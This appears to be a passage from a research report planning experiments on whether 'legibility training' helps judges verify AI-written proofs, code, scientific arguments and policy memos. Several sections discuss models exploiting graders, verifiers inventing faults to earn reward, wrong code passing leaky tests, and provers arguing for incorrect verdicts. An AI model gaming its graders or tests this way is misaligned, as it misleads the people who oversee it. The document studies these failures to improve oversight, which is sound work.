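(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,\qquad p\approx 0.05
$$

The true error rate could well be higher than 5%. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and some errors are subtle enough for both judges to miss, which counts as agreement. Judges could also decline to grade a proof they found too complex or convoluted. This was sensible for building a dataset, but in a legibility experiment it would remove the outputs that legibility training is supposed to improve. The experiment should keep these proofs, even if they take an expert hours to grade.

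If three experts graded each proof and the majority verdict were used, the error rate would fall from 5% to about 0.7%, again assuming independent mistakes. The actual improvement would be smaller, because all three experts may miss a well-hidden gap. Proofs at the level of current research are even harder to grade. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten such problems and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

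### How reliably models grade proofs

Language models can now do some of this work, but their scores vary greatly with the task:

| Grader | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Mark each proof correct or incorrect | 90.8% accuracy |
| An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Open Proof Corpus | The same | 88.1% accuracy |
| o3, the most accurate of five models | Give each proof one of four grades, without a reference solution | 54.0% accuracy |
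| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reference solution and marking guidelines | Score proofs by 14 models | Correlation of 0.93–0.96 with experts' average scores |

The first two results come from Dekoninck and colleagues, who consider GPT-5 about as good as a person at this task. That seems fair, because if about 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of the judges', its measured accuracy of 90.8% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 95%.

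The other two results come from Luong and colleagues. The 54.0% can't be compared directly with GPT-5's much higher score, because guessing among four grades would get only about 25% and the grader had to distinguish a correct proof from an "almost" correct one. The high correlations overstate how well the grader judges individual proofs, because averaging over 30 problems cancels out many of its mistakes, whereas balanced accuracy depends on each verdict. Luong and colleagues found that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions. If legibility training changed a model's style of proof, such a grader might penalise the model for that change.

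*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a study of ways to get better contest proofs from existing models, warns that the same grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs and treats expert grading as the gold standard. It suggests that when the grader and the experts disagree, the system writing the proofs may have been exploiting the grader. A model grader could therefore help experts find possible errors, but experts should decide the final reference labels.

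The most relevant training experiment is the one that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They argue that rewarding final answers leaves models bad at judging proofs, and that such models often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s′*, the main part of the reward was

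$$
R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|
$$

A verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invents the fault it reports. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. Because the second model both supplied part of the reward and measured the improvement, some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write what that model rates highly.

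Shao and colleagues then trained a prover to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. Expert graders gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates, when it used extensive computing. This resembles legibility training, but the prover started from the verifier's own weights, so the verifier was not the weaker model. The experiments measured whether the proofs were correct, and the verifier's approval doesn't show that people could check them more easily. Retention at this rung requires a model trained on natural-language proofs, and the same method might produce one if the verifier were smaller.

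Invented faults also matter for human judges. A judge who rejects a proof because of a valid step still gets full credit if the proof has a mistake elsewhere. Asking judges to identify the faulty step would show how often this happens.

### Why a formal proof does not certify the prose

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why we can't label natural-language proofs by having a model translate them into Lean and counting a proof as correct if its translation passes.

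One of their examples uses the polynomial from earlier. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because when x is 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave ChatGPT the wrong proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation instead, so Lean accepted the formal proof even though the prose proof was wrong.

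When a model translates a prose proof into Lean, it keeps revising the Lean proof until the checker accepts it, but the checker doesn't check the prose. If the original argument is invalid, the model can succeed only by finding a different one. Even after translating the Lean proof back into prose, someone would still have to compare the two arguments.

The mismatch also occurs in much longer work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It released a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and its proof takes a different route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan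 Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. But their claim covers every possible mathematical text. In an experiment with one-page proofs, an expert can still compare each proof with its formal version, though doing so is tedious.

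### A paired test

A formal proof still tells the experimenter for certain that the theorem is true, so only the argument can be wrong. It also gives a complete list of steps against which to compare the prose. A paired test could use both advantages:

1. Collect short theorems with formal proofs that Lean accepts, and have experts confirm that each formal statement matches the informal claim.
2. Give each formal proof to the starting model, the correctness-only model and the legibility-trained model, and ask each of them to write the same argument in prose.
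3. Have experts compare the prose with the formal steps. Keep only the theorems for which all three models wrote a faithful and correct version.
4. Make a flawed copy of each version by removing or changing the same necessary step.
5. Show each judge one version of each theorem, intact or flawed, and ask whether the argument proves the theorem and, if not, where it fails.

A correct proof might show that the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), that the square is never negative, and that x + 1 is not negative because x is at least −1. To plant a gap, the experimenter removes the step about x + 1. The remaining argument would apply to every number, even though the polynomial equals −9 when x is −2. Knowing that the theorem is true does not help judges find the gap, because the theorem is true in both versions.

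Mathematicians often leave out routine steps, so not every omission is an error. As a rough check, the experimenter can delete the corresponding formal step in Lean and see whether Lean's automatic tools fill it in. If they do, the omission may be too small to count. But a step that is easy for a program can still be hard for a person, so experts should have to agree that the prose no longer proves the theorem.

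In the formal half of the test, judges would see each informal claim next to a formal statement. The experimenter would have altered half of these statements, for example by changing −1 to 1. Judges would answer different questions in the two halves of the test, but about the same theorems. It would be unsurprising if legibility training helped with the prose and not with the formal statements, since the models in this design wrote only the prose. The formal half is mainly useful for showing how much checking remains after Lean has verified a proof.

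A limitation of this design is that putting a given proof into prose is easier than finding one, and a model may explain someone else's argument more clearly than its own. The experimenter should therefore also collect proofs that the three models wrote from scratch and separately report judges' accuracy on the natural errors in those proofs.

### Whether OpenAI's manuscripts could supply the pairs

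On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. They seem a promising source of paired formal and natural-language proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the company withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, and that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, so if each family has one main result, there are roughly 156 candidates. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs.

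The corrections may be as useful as the proofs. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so an experimenter could compare a flawed argument with its repair. This would be useful because errors that weren't planted and have already been located are rare. But there are few corrections, and some concerned hypotheses or citations rather than the reasoning.

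The manuscripts are a poor fit for the main test. Nobody has established that the prose and Lean versions contain the same arguments, and the Navier–Stokes case shows that they may not. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data. The article also quotes the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt calling some of the texts AI slop, and reports that a colleague of another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. If specialists struggle, judges with limited time would guess. None of the three models being tested wrote the manuscripts, so judging them as they stand would reveal nothing about legibility training. They could, however, supply theorems and formal proofs for the three models to explain.

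Other collections have similar limits. Quartz (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs that contain no "sorry". Ten research results are too few for a main test. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) reports that the start-up Axiom pairs readable proofs with Lean versions, and that some of its work has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Referees have at least read the prose of the published work, but it is still research mathematics.

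The Open Proof Corpus is probably a better starting point. Part of it uses problems from PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate contest problems with formal statements, and people have already graded the natural-language proofs. When Dekoninck and colleagues built the corpus, formal proofs were scarcer because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many of these problems in prose as the best formal prover did in Lean. Newer provers can probably supply many of the missing formal proofs. The experimenter would still have to match each formal proof to the prose by hand, but that should take an expert hours at most for an undergraduate problem, and a judge with some mathematical training could follow the result.

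## Code with partial tests

A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof, whereas a software test runs a program on one input and checks whether the output is as expected. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places software in the middle ground of verification because tests make code easier to check automatically than ordinary prose but are less comprehensive than proof checkers.

An experimenter can also remove some of the tests without changing the task or the program. Code is therefore the best of these domains for finding out whether verifiability itself affects the benefit of legibility training.

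### What passing the tests establishes

A program that passes a set of tests, or test suite, is correct on the inputs tested but may be wrong on others. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give the example of a function that should return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The benchmark's tests used numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which happen to come out of a set in the right order, so the program passed. If both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, it returns them as 8, 1, 6.

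The chance of missing a bug is easy to calculate if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the program will face. If a bug affects 5% of inputs, each test has a 95% chance of missing it, and *n* tests all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ:

| Random tests | Chance that the program passes them all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Rarer bugs are much harder to catch with random tests. A bug that affects 1 input in 10,000 gets past 100 such tests 99% of the time, so programmers deliberately test unusual inputs such as empty lists.

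The chance that a passing program is wrong depends on both these figures and how often the model writes bugs. If half its programs are correct and the other half have a bug that each test has a 5% chance of catching, about 60 wrong programs pass 10 tests for every 100 correct ones, so 37% of the passing programs are wrong.

A wrong program is more likely to get through when a model has many attempts at the same tests. A single program that fails on 5% of inputs has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests. If a model writes 200 such programs, each with a different bug, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. Reinforcement learning then rewards that program as if it were correct. Repetition doesn't correct the mistake because, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time.

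The same problem arises without training if a model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that extra attempts can't reduce the probability that a passing program is wrong. That probability was higher for weaker models on two sets of short programming problems.

Imperfect tests don't always do much harm in training, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared models trained on ordinary tests with models trained on stronger ones. After 400 training steps, the stronger tests had raised the pass rate on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the average benefit. The result may not extend to much weaker checks, such as the two easy tests per problem that Wen and colleagues used as a reward. On the ladder, the risk from imperfect tests mainly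 concerns the model trained on code itself.

### Wrong code that passes and right code that fails

A test suite can accept incorrect code because it never triggers the bug, or reject correct code because it checks for behavior the task didn't require. Both errors are common in well-known benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues documented the first error in 2023. They raised HumanEval's average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. The scores of 26 models fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had per problem. Two models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests now scored higher, and some of the benchmark's reference solutions were wrong.

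Larger tasks have the same weakness. The tests in SWE-bench come from the changes developers made to fix real problems in their software. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers write such tests to check one particular fix, and the tests may be poor at distinguishing other correct fixes from wrong ones. In one task, a program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The test used only a password that was already text, so 25 fixes that left out the conversion passed.

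Yu and colleagues used language models to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that engineers had checked by hand. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes (19.78%) that had passed the old ones, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of these rejections could be mistaken because models wrote the tests, although the method includes steps to loosen tests that reject valid alternatives. The number of errors found also depends on how thoroughly researchers strengthen the tests. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier effort, found 169 wrongly accepted fixes in the same benchmark, but according to Yu and colleagues it strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks, while their own method did so for about half.

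OpenAI's audits found many tests with the opposite fault. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

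The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. But the roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of all 500. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and fixes during training, which could help them guess what an unfair test requires. A legibility experiment would therefore need new or private tasks.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated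 review. Even experts who can see the reference solution don't always agree on whether a test suite is adequate.

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. This adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

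The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others only for poor code quality, such as verbosity. Merge decisions would therefore be a poor reference label for correctness, but the maintainers' verdicts on whether the code works would be useful. METR also cautions that the models had no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers usually get. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025.

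Faulty tests would distort a legibility experiment that used their results as reference labels. If one in five passing programs is really wrong and all failing programs are wrong, a perfect judge accepts only 80% of the programs labelled correct, so its measured balanced accuracy is 90%. If legibility training made hidden bugs easier to spot, judges would be marked wrong for spotting them, and the gain would look smaller than it is.

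### What makes code legible

A judge who can't run a program has to work out what it does by reading it. This is easier when the judge can trace an input through the code by hand, which helps if intermediate results have clear names and each part does one thing. It also helps if the author states *invariants*, conditions that should hold every time the program reaches a certain point. This program should return the largest number in a non-empty list:

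```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
        # best is the largest number so far
    return best
```

The program returns the largest number in any list that contains a positive number, but for −3 and −7 it returns 0. Its comment states an invariant that a judge can test, that `best` is the largest number so far. After the program reads −3, the largest number so far is −3, but `best` is still 0. A judge who checks the comment against this case finds the bug, but one who trusts the comment may be more likely to accept the program than if it had no comment.

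Comments can make code more legible or only more persuasive. To find out which, the experimenter could show each program to some judges with its comments and to others without them. If the comments raise acceptance of wrong programs as much as acceptance of correct ones, they are only persuasive. Planted bugs need extra care because changing a line without changing its comment creates a mismatch that reveals the bug, while a model that misunderstands a task will probably write code and comments that agree.

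When a model changes existing software, the judge has to check everything the change touches, so there is less to check if the model changes only what the task requires. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that faulty additional changes accounted for 36.4% of the fixes it classed as certainly incorrect.

### Letting the judge ask questions

In the closest existing experiment, a weak model questioned a stronger one about a program. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, paired a correct solution to each of 4,877 programming problems with a version containing a subtle bug. GPT-4o-mini planted the bugs, typically by changing about seven characters. The researchers kept only buggy versions that were valid Python and failed at least one test, and they removed all comments.

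GPT-4o-mini was also the verifier, which had to accept or reject each program. In the simplest version of the new method, it could first question GPT-4o, the prover, which had instructions to argue for one verdict whether or not that verdict was correct. The researchers trained both models for eight rounds by fine-tuning them on the conversations in which they earned a reward. With one prover, or with two that couldn't communicate with each other, the verifier's accuracy was around 11% higher than that of a verifier trained to work alone.

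Part of this advantage may come from a poorly trained baseline. The lone verifier started out rejecting too many programs, and training made this worse because it learned only from its own correct verdicts. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with the true labels in part of the training data, its average accuracy rose substantially, while the versions with provers changed little. But questions also helped before any training, at every level of difficulty.

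Hammond and Adam-Day also counted the programs that the verifier misjudged ten times out of ten. Most of the methods with provers produced fewer of these than the lone verifier, a difference that average accuracy alone wouldn't show. A legibility experiment could similarly have several judges assess each program and report which wrong programs all of them accept.

Debate, in which one prover argues for the program and another against it, did less well with the original training because the verifier rejected too often. The researchers suggest that it is easier to argue that one line contains a bug than that no line does. Human judges may show a similar bias, which the experimenter could detect by reporting accuracy on correct and incorrect programs separately as well as balanced accuracy.

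The experiment suggests that explanations from a stronger model can help a weaker one check code, even when the stronger model sometimes argues for the wrong answer. It doesn't show that a model can learn to write more legible code, because the prover only answered questions about existing programs. Both models trained on code, so the experiment also didn't test transfer from mathematics.

### Varying the tests that judges see

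An experimenter can test how verifiability affects legibility, while keeping task difficulty and subject constant, by showing judges the same programs with different numbers of test results. The starting model, the correctness-only model and the legibility-trained model first write programs for the same tasks without seeing any tests. A large hidden test suite then supplies the reference labels. The experimenter selects 100 tests from this suite and shows judges the results of all 100, 50, 10 or none. Each judge sees a given program only once. Judges cannot run the programs, because they could then replace the missing tests with their own.

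The hidden suite has to be much better than an ordinary one. Yu and colleagues built theirs by finding relevant lines that the existing tests never ran. They also had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, so that they could add tests to catch them. Experts should also review a sample of the labels. A lower pass rate on the hidden tests doesn't by itself show that a model has exploited the visible ones. *OWE-Bench* (2026) notes that the gap can also arise because the hidden cases are harder, and compares it with the gap for a reference design where one exists.

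The percentage of tests shown is only a rough guide to verifiability, because some tests catch far more wrong programs than others. Liu and colleagues cut their tests from 764 per problem to an average of 16 and found the reduced sets about as effective. The experimenter should therefore choose the partial test sets at random, draw new ones for each program, and report what share of wrong programs each set catches.

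The simplest analysis, which compares the gain across all the programs, can be misleading. Suppose that half the programs are correct and the rest have a 5% bug, and that judges reject any program that fails a visible test. Otherwise they have to rely on reading. They accept 90% of correct programs from either model, but reject 30% of the remaining wrong programs from the correctness-only model and 50% of those from the legibility-trained model. With these invented figures, balanced accuracy would be:

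| Visible tests | Correctness-only model | Legibility-trained model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 74.0% | 80.0% | 6.0 |
| None | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |

The gain from legibility training grows as the number of tests falls, even though the training improves judges' reading by the same amount in every row. This is because code that has passed 100 tests has hardly any bugs left for a reader to find. Similarly, readers have little left to find in a formal proof once Lean has checked whether it is valid.

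A second analysis should therefore use only programs that pass all 100 visible tests, with about half of the programs failing the hidden suite. Judges then have to find every bug by reading the code, however many test results they see. The tests still help by showing what the task requires and which cases already work. The 100 tests will catch all but a few natural bugs, so the experimenter will probably have to plant some that they miss.

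If the gain on these programs stays about the same as the tests are removed (for example 6, 5, 6 and 6 points), legibility training helps people read code whether or not they have tests. A smaller gain on scientific argument or policy analysis would then more likely come from something other than the lack of tests, such as the knowledge those subjects require.

A gain that falls across the four conditions, such as 8, 6, 3 and 1 points, would mean that judges need the tests to benefit from the training. For instance, the trained model might label each case its program handles, which helps only if the judge can see the right result for that case. Because the programs are identical in all four conditions, the decline would be strong evidence that removing a check reduces the benefit of legibility training. It wouldn't show how large the decline should be for policy analysis, where verdicts can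 also take years and some questions have no correct answer.

The gain could also be close to zero no matter how many tests judges see. We would learn nothing about the effect of verifiability from that result, but the comparison with the starting model would help show whether there was any damage to prevent.

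## Scientific argument and policy analysis

A large hidden test suite can label most programs correctly, but nothing similar exists for a scientific argument or a policy analysis. The experimenter has to take reference labels from other evidence, which may be wrong. *Label noise* is the rate at which reference labels are wrong. Some policy questions also have no correct answer for a label to record.

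### Labels for scientific arguments

A label can apply to an argument's conclusion or to its reasoning. Suppose a researcher finds that people who take vitamin tablets live longer, and concludes that the tablets prolong life. The conclusion might be true, but the argument is weak because people who take vitamins may be healthier to begin with. Judges in a legibility experiment read the argument, so the label should record whether the evidence presented supports the conclusion.

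Replication, which tests a claim on new data, mostly provides labels for conclusions. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers, replicated 151 of 274 published claims (55.1%). A claim counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant result in the same pattern. The paper also applies thirteen methods of judging success, and the share of successes ranges from 28.6% to 74.8%. If the strictest and most lenient methods covered the same claims, they would give different labels to at least 46% of them.

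People can also predict replication results fairly well without new data. Two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Judges might therefore evaluate claims accurately by asking whether they sound plausible, regardless of the model's argument. The experimenter could show some judges only the claim to measure how much the argument helps.

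Reanalysing the original data comes closer to testing the reasoning. For 100 papers, SCORE had at least five analysts each test the same question in their own way. Of these analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% reached the opposite conclusion. Reanalysis can also label individual sentences. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to rerun ten published studies with alternative methods. Five of the studies included a claim of robustness that their own data didn't support. A judge could assess such a claim separately, though here AI agents decided which alternative methods were valid.

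Later corrections provide natural errors that someone has already located, as with the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised. A correction is much better evidence that an argument is flawed than a lack of corrections is that an argument is sound, because most papers may never be checked thoroughly. SCORE found available data for only 24% of 600 papers, so outsiders would have had trouble finding errors in the analysis of the rest.

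The experimenter can also plant a flaw in a sound argument. In the original, for example, researchers might assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, find that those on the drug recover two days sooner, and conclude that the drug speeds recovery. In the flawed copy, the patients choose their own treatment, but the researchers draw the same conclusion. The experimenter can be almost certain that the copy is flawed, but has to rely on experts' judgment that the original is sound. Experts also have to label the errors that models make on their own, so it matters how often the experts agree.

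### How often expert reviewers agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often two committees disagree about the same paper. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that another committee had the same paper. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. In both years, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

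The 23.0% could be too low or too high as a measure of disagreement. It counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews, and excluding those papers raises it to 26.6%. But many decisions were close calls, and the original figure falls to 16.0% if a rejection and an ordinary acceptance count as agreement whenever either committee marked its decision as borderline.

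Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to the reviewers' scores. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$
y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}
$$

where $f_i$ is the part that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for the shared part and 1.27 for personal opinion, so once the model allows for generosity, about half the variation in scores is a matter of individual opinion. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any bias that all reviewers have in common, such as a liking for papers with many equations.

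The grading of mathematical proofs provides a comparison. Suppose that every paper either deserves acceptance or doesn't, and that committees make independent mistakes at the same rate $p$ in both directions. Then

$$
2p(1-p)=0.23,\qquad p\approx 0.13
$$

The same calculation gave about 5% for a single expert grading a proof. Because most papers don't deserve acceptance under these assumptions, a 13% error rate would make about half of the committee's acceptances wrong. Of 1,000 papers, about 129 would deserve acceptance, and the committee would accept 112 of those and 116 of the others. A perfect judge scored against the committee's decisions would appear right on only 49% of the accepted papers and 98% of the rejected ones, a balanced accuracy of about 73%.

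Acceptance is a poor label for correctness because reviewers also consider whether a paper is new and interesting. A panel for a legibility experiment should answer a narrower question, such as whether the data support the main conclusion. This would probably reduce disagreement but not remove it. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected four papers over a "fatal flaw" even though one committee had accepted them, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

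### Many teams, one dataset

Experts can also disagree about what data show when they analyse the data themselves. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates ranged from odds 11% lower for dark-skinned players to odds nearly three times as high. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their peers' ratings of the analyses readily explained the differences.

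Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, ran a larger study with 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using surveys from 31 countries. All the researchers were guaranteed co-authorship whatever they found, so they had little reason to prefer a striking result. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which gave 89 conclusions in total:

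| Conclusion | Number |
|---|---|
| The data count against the hypothesis | 54 |
| The data support the hypothesis | 23 |
| These data cannot test the hypothesis | 12 |

If the data give one answer to the question, at least 23 of the 77 definite conclusions (30%) were wrong. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common features of the analyses and the teams, but 95.2% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

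In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The surveys asked about six areas of policy, including pensions, housing and jobs, and immigration might affect support for some and not others. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis.

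Both points seem right, but Engzell's matters more for reference labels, because two teams that answer different questions can both be correct. The football study has a similar problem. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a multi-analyst study in epidemiology, describes a reanalysis that found four interpretations of the football question and attributed the varied results to the question being unclear.

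Analysts can still disagree when the question is precise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. Another model judged 67% of the 4,946 analyses valid. Even the valid analyses sometimes disagreed about the direction of an effect, for example on whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. The agents' conclusions also depended on their instructions. Agents told to look hard for supporting evidence backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible.

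### How noisy the labels would be

These studies measure different things, so their figures give only a rough idea of the label noise at each rung:

| Reference label | Evidence | Implied label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's verdict on whether a formal proof is valid | The program checks every step | Close to zero |
| One expert's grade for a natural-language proof | Experts disagreed on 9.6% of proofs | About 5%, or more if experts miss the same errors |
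| Passing the original tests, for code | Stronger tests rejected about 20% of passing fixes | About 20% of "correct" labels |
| A committee's decision on a research paper | Committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers | About 13%, if each paper has a right verdict |
| One team's conclusion from a dataset | 23 of 77 definite conclusions went against the majority | At least 30%, if the question has one answer |
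| A policy recommendation | Its correctness may depend on values | Undefined where no fact settles it |

The noise tends to rise down the table, though not at every step. This is only partly due to the subject, since a committee deciding whether a scientific paper is good enough for a conference also has a vaguer task than an expert deciding whether a proof is valid. The experimenter can reduce the noise on scientific arguments by asking narrower questions and using planted flaws, but still has to measure the remaining noise in the actual labels by having a second panel judge a sample of the same outputs.

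### Research written by AI agents

The models in a legibility experiment would write their own scientific arguments, and recent work shows how experts assess such writing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

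The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. A reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a small sample, although a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures.

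Original authors make unusually good judges because they have spent months on the question. AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms, and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that this reviewer might reject everything. The sample contained no good papers, so there was no way to tell, and balanced accuracy can't be calculated either. A legibility experiment that used open-ended research might also produce no correct outputs.

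One researcher had 12 models reproduce a published AI experiment in which two programs argue about what digit an image shows, and one of them has to lie. To learn more from failures, the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. One error in the nearly correct attempts was a missing minus sign, which made the two programs cooperate instead of compete. If judges assessed each requirement separately, an attempt that met ten of them would provide ten correct items and four incorrect ones. This works well for reproducing a known experiment, but for new research, experts would have to write the requirements without knowing the answer and might leave out the most important one.

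The agents' first versions were so hard to follow that Kirgis and colleagues asked for a rewrite, and one reviewer still found the result "dense and heavily hedged". When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. This can make a paper more accurate without making it more useful, because a sufficiently hedged claim can hardly be wrong. The experimenter should therefore set the claim that each argument has to support, since a model could otherwise improve its judges' accuracy by claiming less.

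### The parts of a policy memo

A policy analysis usually combines several kinds of statement. This invented memo is short enough to take apart:

> Ending bus fares would cost the town £2 million a year. The town has a surplus of £3 million a year, so it could pay for free buses without raising taxes. When a neighbouring town ended fares, car traffic fell by 5%. Traffic here will fall by at least 3% within a year. The town could spend the money on road repairs instead, but easier travel for poor residents matters more than smoother roads. The town should therefore end bus fares.

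| Statement | Type | Possible reference label |
|---|---|---|
| The surplus is £3 million a year | Factual claim | The town's accounts |
| The town could pay without raising taxes | Inference from stated premises | Experts' verdict on whether it follows from the two figures |
| Traffic will fall by at least 3% within a year | Forecast | Traffic counts a year after fares end |
| Easier travel matters more than smoother roads | Value judgement | None |
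| The town should end bus fares | Recommendation | None, though experts can judge whether it follows from the premises |

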